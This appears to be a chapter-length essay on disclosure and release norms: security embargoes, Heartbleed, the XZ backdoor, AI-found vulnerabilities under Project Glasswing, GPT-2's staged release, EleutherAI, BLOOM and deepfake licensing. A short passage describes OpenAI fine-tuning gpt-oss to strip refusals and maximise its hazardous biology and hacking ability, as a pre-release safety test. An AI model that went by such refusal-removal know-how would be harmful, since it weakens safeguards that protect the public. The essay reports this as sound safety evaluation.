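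Members may tell only colleagues who need to know. They may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They can't warn customers or give them an unexplained fix early. A member who leaks information must tell the list immediately, investigate and report back. When the embargo ends, the original reporter must publish enough detail for people outside the list to fix the flaw.

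After Marc Deslauriers objected that a week was not much time to prepare and test an update, the list's administrator, Solar Designer (2012), defended short embargoes in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*. Solar Designer argued that distributors who finish early don't have to hold back their updates, users get fixes sooner, and there is less time for a leak or for somebody else to find the flaw. Many embargoes are short. Openwall's records show that two flaws in Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, spent just under five days on the list in January 2025.

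If 40 people receive the details of a flaw and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, by the same formula as in the unilateralist's curse. If halving the embargo also halves each person's chance of leaking, the figure drops to 18%. Telling only 20 people has the same effect, but then the other 20 can't prepare a fix.

People also have reasons to break an embargo on purpose. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, the security veteran Space Rogue (2026) complained in November that others in the industry had published a serious vulnerability about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue's own employer had kept quiet and prepared protections for its customers. The early publishers presumably wanted attention. Excluding offenders is a more practical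 punishment here than in a standards body, because removing a member who leaks makes the secret safer for everyone who stays.

### Heartbleed

Many web servers encrypt their traffic with the OpenSSL library. From March 2012, new versions contained a flaw that let anyone on the internet read small pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys. About half a million websites were vulnerable when the public learned of the flaw, named Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014.

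Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in March 2014. Google began fixing its own servers, and told OpenSSL on 1 April. Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many other websites, also heard early, but Yahoo and Amazon did not. On 7 April Red Hat told the distributors' mailing list that an important OpenSSL fix was coming, without saying what it was. Several distributions asked for the details and got them, but Ubuntu was still waiting for an answer when the flaw became public.

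OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April. It moved the date earlier because Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, had independently found the same flaw. Two discoveries so close together suggested that others might know about it too.

Some unevenness in who hears early is hard to avoid, since telling every affected company would have meant telling thousands of people. Protecting Cloudflare early also protected all the sites behind it. But nobody had agreed in advance who should hear first, so companies with the right contacts found out before others with just as many users to protect. Openwall's admission rules are fairer because applicants know them beforehand, though the rules cover only operating systems.

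Heartbleed also showed how little money went into OpenSSL, which much of the web relied on. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within three weeks the Linux Foundation had set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and about ten other companies each promised it at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, among other things.

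Contributing $100,000 was probably worth it for each of these firms whatever the others did, because the sum was tiny compared with what another Heartbleed could cost them. So this was probably not a social dilemma, even though every company would rather have somebody else pay for shared software. The Linux Foundation gave them a place to send the money and a list of projects that needed it. The harder problem was identifying those projects before something went wrong.

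### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, is part of nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin maintained it for years, mostly alone and unpaid. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful improvements. The following spring, accounts with little other activity complained on the mailing list that Collin was slow and pushed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-standing mental health problems. Tan was the obvious person to help, and by March 2023 was publishing official releases.

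In February 2024, a little over two years after that first contribution, Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker take control of a great many Linux servers. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, but the length of the operation and the complaints that helped it succeed suggest an organised group.

Tan gained authority the way open projects say people should, by doing good work for a long time. That record showed that Tan was competent and reliable, but not what Tan wanted. Debian checks a little more, because its developers meet in person and sign each other's cryptographic keys. Collin knew Tan only by email, and nobody else had offered the help that Tan did.

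Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in March 2024. Freund was running speed tests on a development version of Debian and noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. Freund traced the delay to XZ, compared the packaged release with the public code, and found that somebody had tampered with the release. Test versions of several distributions had already included it, but it had not reached the stable versions that most servers use.

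Coordinated disclosure normally starts with a private message to the maintainer. In this case the maintainer was the suspect, so Freund told Debian's security team and the distributors' list instead. He published his findings about a day later, on 29 March, which gave distributors enough time to prepare to remove the bad version.

### What "many eyes" explains

Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote an influential account of open source in the 1990s, argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Freund's discovery partly supports this. If XZ had been a closed product, an outsider who noticed slow logins could have complained to the vendor, but probably couldn't have found the cause alone. After Freund published his findings, people around the world analyzed the backdoor within days.

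But the first clue to Tan's attack came from a timing measurement, not from reading code. Tan's changes were public, but part of the attack was only in the packaged release, which reviewers seldom compared with the main code. Heartbleed was also in public code, for two years, but few people were paid to read that code or had any particular reason to. So "many eyes" is a good explanation of how quickly people understand a problem once somebody points to it, but a much weaker reason to expect that anybody will look in the first place.

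AI has since supplied a lot more readers, who don't get bored.

### More reports than people to handle them

Language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company also says that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI-written reports and now receive good ones. Good reports are better for security, but they take maintainers more work than false ones because a real flaw needs a fix, an advisory and a release.

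VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the CVE catalogue had gained 93,450 new entries in 2026 by 9 November. That is roughly twice the total for all of 2025. The number of entries is a poor measure of danger, since some projects record almost any bug that might matter for security, but somebody had to deal with each one.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl received three or four security reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers handled them and usually sent a first reply within an hour. By the 24 October 2026 issue of the newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg was getting about ten a day, roughly twenty times as many. The October release had fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and 13 more were already confirmed.

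Maintainers can't simply ignore minor reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability, another organisation will. Many of the new reports involve combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg writes that all the key maintainers feel overloaded.

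Other projects are also short of people. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, plan to stop in April 2027. In *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026, Stenberg thought it unlikely that a new team would appear before they leave.

### Counting Glasswing's fixes

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models, which are very good at finding security flaws, so that they can fix their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself, and had scanned more than 1,000 projects by the time of its first update. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for this open-source work, which on 2 November stood as follows:

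| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through all the stages, since 3,225 went directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to see every report.

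A week later, Poireault (2026) reported much lower figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, with 217 vulnerabilities fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck had taken these counts from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings. The counts are correct, but the article describes 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276 ledger entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. It is 92% of those entries and 13% of all 37,966 candidates. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,276 entries.

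Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources in *Glasswing* and found that Anthropic's 629 and Garrity's 217 measure different things. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied, while only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is probably the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, but it still means that only 12% of the reported flaws had a known fix. Many of the reports were recent, since the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries in the previous two months, so some of the remaining flaws will still be fixed.

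eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the first 530 serious flaws, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic and the maintainers also disagree about what counts as a useful finding. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of 34 company reports about curl, Stenberg rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and has yet to decide on nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers who receive many "critical" reports that turn out to be minor may take longer to reach one that is critical.

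Garrity notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. He may be right, but the number would also be low if the programme got flaws fixed before attackers found them. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Anthropic sells the models, so both companies benefit if people believe their accounts.

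The ledger is a compromise between secrecy and a public record. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the flaw, and changing one letter of the description would produce a different string. When the embargo ends and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered the text. The hash doesn't prove that the finding is correct, and the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records. Still, the ledger let outsiders follow and criticise a programme whose contents were mostly secret.

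### Shorter embargoes, or none

An embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that another person finds it, or about 9% over 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to about 60%, and cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers it to 26%. These figures are invented, but maintainers have seen the risk move in the same direction. Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI had found, and to stop "trying to pretend" that an embargo was worthwhile. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed other maintainers who seemed to agree, including those of the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system.

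Even a hint can now be enough to reveal a security flaw. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes posting a public fix for a web library and seeing attempts to exploit the flaw on a live server within minutes. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough description. This is awkward for projects that used to fix serious bugs in public without drawing attention to them, relying on nobody noticing why a change mattered.

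Several projects changed their rules in 2026. The security group for CPAN, the main archive of Perl software, gave much the same reason as Stanley, that users need timely warnings to protect themselves, even if no fix exists yet (CPANSec, 2026). Some Perl package authors objected. The desktop project GNOME had a more practical reason. It found that most maintainers who fix a bug during the embargo do so in the first 30 days, as Coopersmith (2026) relays in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*. GNOME (2026) thought a shorter deadline would probably work better even without AI. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says different models are increasingly finding the same bugs.

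The Linux kernel went further in November. Its new reporting guide, covered in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), has separate rules for AI-found bugs, which go through the public process with no embargo. According to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), this is because so many people are finding the same bugs that secrecy only delays the fix.

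| Who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CPAN's security group | 28-day embargo | 14 days |
| GNOME | 90-day deadline | 30 days, from 1 August 2026 |
| curl | All reports private | Low- and medium-severity flaws public, from 26 October 2026 |
| Linux kernel | Private reports and short embargoes | AI-found bugs public |
| Anthropic, for flaws it reports | 90-day deadline | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others, from 1 January 2027 |

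curl's change is the most interesting, because it uses openness to deal with a shortage of people. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes before a release, as many of them already do afterwards with their own AI tools. Attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, which Stenberg regrets but accepts. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so only a small part of the work stays private. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, thinks other projects should do something similar.

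That seems right for minor flaws, but publishing serious ones early can be harmful. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six Linux flaws became public in October, and that a working attack for one of them was available before the kernel had a fix. Shorter deadlines also don't give projects more maintainers. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch, which should help. It will also make exceptions for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. But the company that finds the flaws still sets the deadline, which volunteers often have to meet.

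### Could developers embargo a dangerous capability?

Temporary secrecy works for most software flaws because a fix exists or soon will, the wait is short, and the people who know about the flaw want the same result. Distributors compete, but none gains much from an attack on another's users. A distributor who thinks an embargo is excessive has to accept it for only a couple of weeks, and can then check and criticise everything in public.

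Suppose researchers find that a popular open-weight model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. As with any released weights, no fix would reach the people who want to misuse them, and the details would still be unsafe to publish after 14 days. Hosting sites and other developers would share an interest in acting quietly, since the sites could stop offering the model and the developers could test their own models before release. This is one argument for confidential reporting of AI incidents. But anyone may have downloaded the weights, and nobody vouched for the people who did, as Openwall's members vouch for one another.

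The prospects are better before release, especially for a model whose dangerous skill is finding software flaws, because those flaws can be fixed. Anthropic took this approach with Glasswing. In May, eWeek reported that the company was keeping its Mythos-class models out of general release while its partners used them for defence. This was in effect an embargo on a capability, which could work only while the weights stayed private. Anthropic couldn't control how long it would last, because by its own account many other companies would soon have equally capable models. Seven months after the programme began, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That count excludes the partners' fixes to their own products, but for open-source projects the head start was clearly too short.

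## GPT-2 and the attempt to agree on withholding models

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, while other people prepared for it, as Anthropic later did with one of its own models. OpenAI hoped that other developers would follow its example. Researchers at the time normally published their models along with their papers, so OpenAI was asking them to give up a habit that most of them valued, and it had no way to make them do so.

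### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue almost any piece of writing for about a page, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was publishing only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today", but it expected AI researchers to need publication norms eventually and offered GPT-2 as a test case.

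The company knew that other groups could build their own copies, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and looking for signs of harm before each step. Selected research partners could study the unpublished versions.

| 2019 | OpenAI publishes | Other developers |
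|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | A Seattle team publishes small versions of Grover, a similar model, and withholds the largest |
| June | | Connor Leahy announces a full-size copy, then withholds it |
| August | 774 million | Researchers at Brown University publish a full-size copy |
| September | | Salesforce publishes a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Seattle team publishes the largest Grover |
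| November | 1.5 billion | |

By August OpenAI had four university partners. Cornell studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, Middlebury studied how extremists might use it, Oregon looked for bias, and Texas tried to detect its output. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that readers had given the text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. It treated the small difference as a reason to publish. But OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version only three months earlier. The version before that had scored 6.07, which is 0.84 points below the full model and more than four times the difference OpenAI used.

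The Middlebury researchers showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Nobody knows whether the staged release helped prevent misuse. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models improved.

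A security embargo gives developers time to write a fix. The nearest equivalent for GPT-2 was a program that could recognise machine-written text, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of the million posts a website receives, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. If it were 99.9% accurate on both kinds, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone, so the nine-month staged release ended without a real defence.

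### Why many researchers objected

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research to study the episode. AI usually advances in small steps across many papers, so researchers found it hard to see why this model in particular was dangerous enough to withhold. One of them joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the record on a standard test by 0.8 points. A laboratory that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming a breakthrough, and university researchers already thought that companies took too much of the credit.

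*OpenAI*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, accepted that misuse was a real concern but argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain dangerous technologies, and that GPT-2 wasn't one of them. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

### The student who changed his mind

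In early June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated the project had taken him about 200 hours and €600–800. Google provided most of the computing power, which Leahy valued at about $43,000, for free through a programme for researchers.

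Leahy assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, but he emailed the company anyway. By the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's developers. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model, with examples from Russian disinformation. Leahy took this seriously but still planned to publish.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that developers needed a habit of caution before somebody built a dangerous model. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break a norm of caution, and he told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". On 13 June Leahy announced he would keep his model private.

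His copy was poor. In *Addendum*, he reported that it scored 109 on a word-prediction test where GPT-2 scored 8.6 (lower is better). He doubted that it was as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. He withheld it partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because releasing it would undermine his message. Shlegeris's argument had therefore protected a norm without making many people safer.

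### The students who published

On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own full-size copy of GPT-2. On standard tests it generally did slightly worse than the original but better than the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce. They had reproduced it by adapting public code from Grover, with no previous experience of language modelling, and reasoned that many others could too. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, and that publishing one would help researchers build defences.

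Google had again donated the computing power, which they valued at about $50,000 for one training run. The whole project used about ten times as much because they trained ten versions, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could probably do it for under $10,000.

The Brown students were right that GPT-2 was easy to copy, but that didn't mean someone else was about to publish it. In August OpenAI wrote that it had talked to more than five groups with copies of GPT-2, and none had yet released a full-size copy.

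### Why persuasion was not enough

Leahy had announced his plan weeks ahead and asked people to argue with him. The Brown students wrote to GPT-2's authors with technical questions and got no reply. They did not tell OpenAI's policy staff what they were planning, so nobody there could try Shlegeris's argument on them. The argument might not have worked, but OpenAI had no reliable way to find the people it needed to persuade. The company complained that other groups kept their models secret and that it often didn't know whom to contact. Linux distributors avoid this problem because their private list has a known contact for each member.

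Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, thought it would be unfair to publish a large copy first. AI21 Labs considered the risk exaggerated but held back out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. Courtesy and reputation can support a norm for a while, but they influence only people who care about them. Salesforce discussed its release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, and then published without contacting OpenAI's policy team. Once one group had published, the others achieved much less by holding back, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

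Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's hardware. If OpenAI had persuaded Google not to help them, it might have delayed all four. But Google had a commercial reason to help, since its chips were briefly the easiest to use for such models and every paper advertised them. Gokaslan recalled that Google's staff asked only that the students release their copy quietly. In January 2020, Google researchers trained their own chatbot and withheld its weights because of the risks.

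Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept comparable models away from malicious users for about four to seven months. That seems fair, though a longer delay would have been difficult. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for around $20. Looking back that year, Clark admitted that a person can be right about a danger and still badly misjudge when it will arrive.

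*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed improving staged release by having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that outside researchers would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. Staged release was also vulnerable to leaks. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

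### EleutherAI

OpenAI offered its next model, the much larger GPT-3, only through its online service. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a group on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to build an open equivalent, and soon named it EleutherAI. Leahy still had access to Google's computing power from his GPT-2 project. In March 2021 the group published two GPT-Neo models, the larger with 2.7 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model Leahy had withheld. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion, that June and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in early 2022.

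*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group with no formal membership. Anyone could join its server, read almost all the discussions and help. Somebody with an idea recruited volunteers and asked for a share of the group's computing power once the project had taken shape. Members thought carefully about releasing their main models, but they could not check everything said in public channels and relied on community norms to keep dangerous information out.

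Some releases involved less deliberation than this suggests. EleutherAI (2021) recalls that the GPT-Neo models sat on hard drives for months because everyone had forgotten about them. For its larger models, the group got processors from the cloud company CoreWeave in return for a promise to publish the weights. The members had planned to publish anyway, but if they had later decided against it, they would have had to break that promise. Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that does not publish its models by default. He explained that sensitive information had been difficult to handle in a community as open as EleutherAI.

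### The argument for publishing large models

EleutherAI had considered the risks and published its reasons for releasing models. The first was that some safety research needs large models, because researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and some abilities appear only at larger sizes. But researchers can have the weights without everyone else having them, as OpenAI's partners did. EleutherAI argued that companies should not decide who gets access, because they have an incentive to play down risks and discourage awkward research. A neutral release board would have addressed much of this concern, but EleutherAI couldn't count on one. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), EleutherAI also acknowledged that publishing might speed up work on making models more capable, though it expected the benefits to be greater.

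EleutherAI also argued that others would build such models anyway. It claimed that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published its paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". As evidence it listed models that well-funded organisations had already built, including Microsoft's Turing-NLG, but Microsoft had not published that model's weights. The list showed that rich organisations could build large models, which is different from letting everyone download one. The prediction also becomes self-fulfilling if each developer publishes because it expects others to do so soon.

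EleutherAI believed that the most dangerous 1% of people would cause nearly all the harm and that nobody could keep the technology from them. If that were true, free downloads would make little difference, but it was a guess. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, in 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from a toxic 4chan board and released the result there as a prank. Kilcher probably would not have trained a 6-billion-parameter model from scratch for that purpose, so free access probably did make a difference in this case.

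EleutherAI's third argument is that decisions about the future of AI should not belong only to the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. Publishing weights lets outsiders study and use a model without a company's permission, but it doesn't give the public a say in whether to publish. EleutherAI moved that decision to a small group of volunteers, who also make an irreversible choice for everyone else when they release a model.

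The group did accept a limit. It said it would not publish a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with one quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3. Leahy later gave a more useful limit, saying that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the best existing ones.

### How BigScience governed BLOOM

BigScience, which built the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, had more formal rules. It grew out of discussions between Hugging Face and the French bodies that build and run Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

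*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes 30 working groups, whose chairs coordinated through regular calls. Before going ahead with a decision, a group was supposed to address every concern raised by people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. This resembles the IETF's rough consensus, but most discussion took place in a private chat that participants needed an invitation to join, though anyone could read the working documents.

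BigScience also wrote an ethical charter that emphasised values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Live meetings alternated with written comments, and more people joined in once there was a first draft to discuss. To adopt the final version, the organisers sent participants a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but made the discussion less detailed. The charter later influenced BLOOM's licence, which restricts some uses of the model.

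The supercomputer was available only for a limited time, so the groups had to do many jobs at once that they would have preferred to do in order. For example, they wanted to settle how to govern the training data before looking for sources, but could not always wait. Participants had a real say in how to build BLOOM, but they never had to decide from scratch whether to publish it, because the organisers had chosen to release it before most of them joined. The original request for computing time emphasised openness, and the project was meant to give researchers a large model.

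### Who decides on a release

Linåker and colleagues studied 14 projects, including EleutherAI and BigScience. To find established projects with outside collaborators, they started from 250 of the most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, by then the main site for sharing models. Their sample includes three grassroots groups, two corporations and two non-profit research institutes. The other seven are a startup, the non-profit arm of another startup, a non-profit organisation, a public research institute, a research consortium, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, and the National Library of Norway.

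Control of open models varies with the type of organisation. Meta runs its Llama models alone, a foundation hosts the RWKV project, and BigScience spread authority across its working groups. Most outsiders join only after the release, so whoever controlled the training usually decides whether to publish. None of these arrangements gives a competing developer a say in that decision.

An agreement among a few large developers to withhold models may not be enough, even though 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. The site holds almost two million models, so 1% is still nearly 20,000, and a dangerous model doesn't have to be popular to do harm.

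### OpenAI returns to open weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that allows almost any use. In July it had postponed the release to run more safety tests. Since users can train away a model's refusals, OpenAI did this itself first, fine-tuning versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, then measuring how well they did.

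These versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service and had rated below its high-risk threshold. In biology they were slightly better than other open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that publishing gpt-oss would not add much to what people could already download. This was a much better test than any OpenAI had run on GPT-2, because OpenAI estimated the worst case before anyone outside the company had the weights.

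Judging a new model against those already available has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about credibility scores in 2019. If each release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger doubles after about 15 releases, even though no single developer has taken a drastic step. A fixed threshold, of the kind researchers proposed in 2026, would not rise with each release.

In 2026 each developer still decided for itself whether to withhold a model. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for much the same reasons that OpenAI had given for GPT-2, while other developers continued to publish weights after very different amounts of testing. EleutherAI, now a non-profit institute with 15 staff, was working on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If these work, developers could publish a model's weights and still make some of its dangerous abilities hard to recover, whether or not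 their competitors agreed to do the same.

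## Deepfake software and licences that restrict use

Developers who publish a program or a model can't stop people from running it, but they can attach conditions. BigScience's licence for BLOOM, for example, lets anyone download the model but bans some uses. Most open source communities reject such bans on principle, so they have to discourage abuse in other ways. Developers of deepfake software, which can put one person's face on another person's body in a video, have had to think about how to discourage abuse more than most developers have.

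### Why open source licences allow every use

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten conditions for a licence. These include not discriminating against any person or group, and not stopping anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The Initiative adopted the rule on fields mainly because it wanted companies to join the community and feared licences that would keep them out, but the rule protects every other kind of user as well. "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too," the Initiative says in a passage quoted in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022).

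The free software movement, which is older and cares more about users' rights than about business, has the same rule. It calls the right to run a program for any purpose "freedom 0", and its founder, Richard Stallman, defends it in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012).

One of Stallman's reasons is practical. An operating system combines the work of thousands of people with different ethical views. If each could ban the uses they disliked, some licences would forbid using a program to process any meat, while others would forbid only pork or only beef. Before each task, users would have to check the licence of every program they needed and of the hundreds of components inside it. Stallman thinks most users would switch to proprietary software. Use restrictions would also prevent developers from combining some code. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which Stallman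 wrote, forbids people to add restrictions of their own, so nobody can lawfully distribute a program that mixes GPL code with code under a "no military use" licence.

People also disagree about which uses are wrong, and their views change. Stallman opposes a ban on military use because he condemns wars of aggression but not self-defence. Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, writes in an essay hosted by Biblioweb that the University of California, Berkeley, once barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. The ban was admirable under apartheid, but people who had built on the program still had to include it in their own versions long after apartheid ended.

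Free software licences depend on copyright, and Stallman doubts that copyright can control what people do with a program once they have it. A licence condition against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A condition against torture would fail because a state that tortures people will ignore the licence, and its courts will dismiss the case.

These arguments work best for general tools. Stallman compares software to a pen, which people can use to write anything, including an order to torture someone. The comparison fits a program that does only one thing less well, and Stallman accepts that programmers needn't write features suited to activities they disapprove of.

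Some programmers want to go further. The Ethical Source movement promotes licences, such as the Hippocratic License, that forbid harmful uses. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, sympathises with the movement's goals. But in *Copyleft Won't Solve All Problems, Just Some of Them* (2022), Kuhn concludes that such terms don't fit with copyleft, the GPL's principle that modified versions must stay under the same licence.

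### Inside a deepfake project

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), David Gray Widder interviewed 11 people who developed, moderated or used an open source deepfake program. The researchers chose this project because it had taken a public stand against abuse. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the researchers also watched the project's chat room and its work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. All 11 were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. The sample is too small to show how common a view is among programmers, but the interviews show in detail how these people reasoned.

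A 2019 study that Widder and colleagues cite found that 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, almost all of it showing female celebrities.

The program grew out of code that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GPL. One of them told Widder that people were free to use the software and "we can't do anything about that", although this leader had helped choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, the licence was hard to change because that required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. One moderator thought that abandoning open source would "kill the project" because the project relied on free help that it would then lose.

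Several participants thought the responsibility lay with the user. One compared the project to a paint company, which nobody blames for an offensive painting. Others said that deepfakes were coming anyway. One leader thought somebody had probably used the program to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have used a rival program. Some argued that more deepfakes would do good by teaching people not to trust videos.

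Coraline Ada Ehmke, who created the Hippocratic License, asks in a discussion of the study whether such justifications are "comforting fictions". The argument that such software was inevitable is at least partly true, because other deepfake programs existed. But a program that is easier to use or gives better results can still increase abuse, and the project's leaders were working to improve both. That work weakens another of the participants' arguments, that deepfakes did little harm because convincing ones were hard to make.

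### What the project did about abuse

The project's leaders nevertheless published a statement that the software was for ethical uses only. They banned anyone who asked for help with pornographic deepfakes, and could ban users without further warning for discussing such material in the chat room. The GPL let users do what they liked with the code, but it did not require anyone to help them. Widder and colleagues describe the leaders' measures as setting a norm that competes with the licence.

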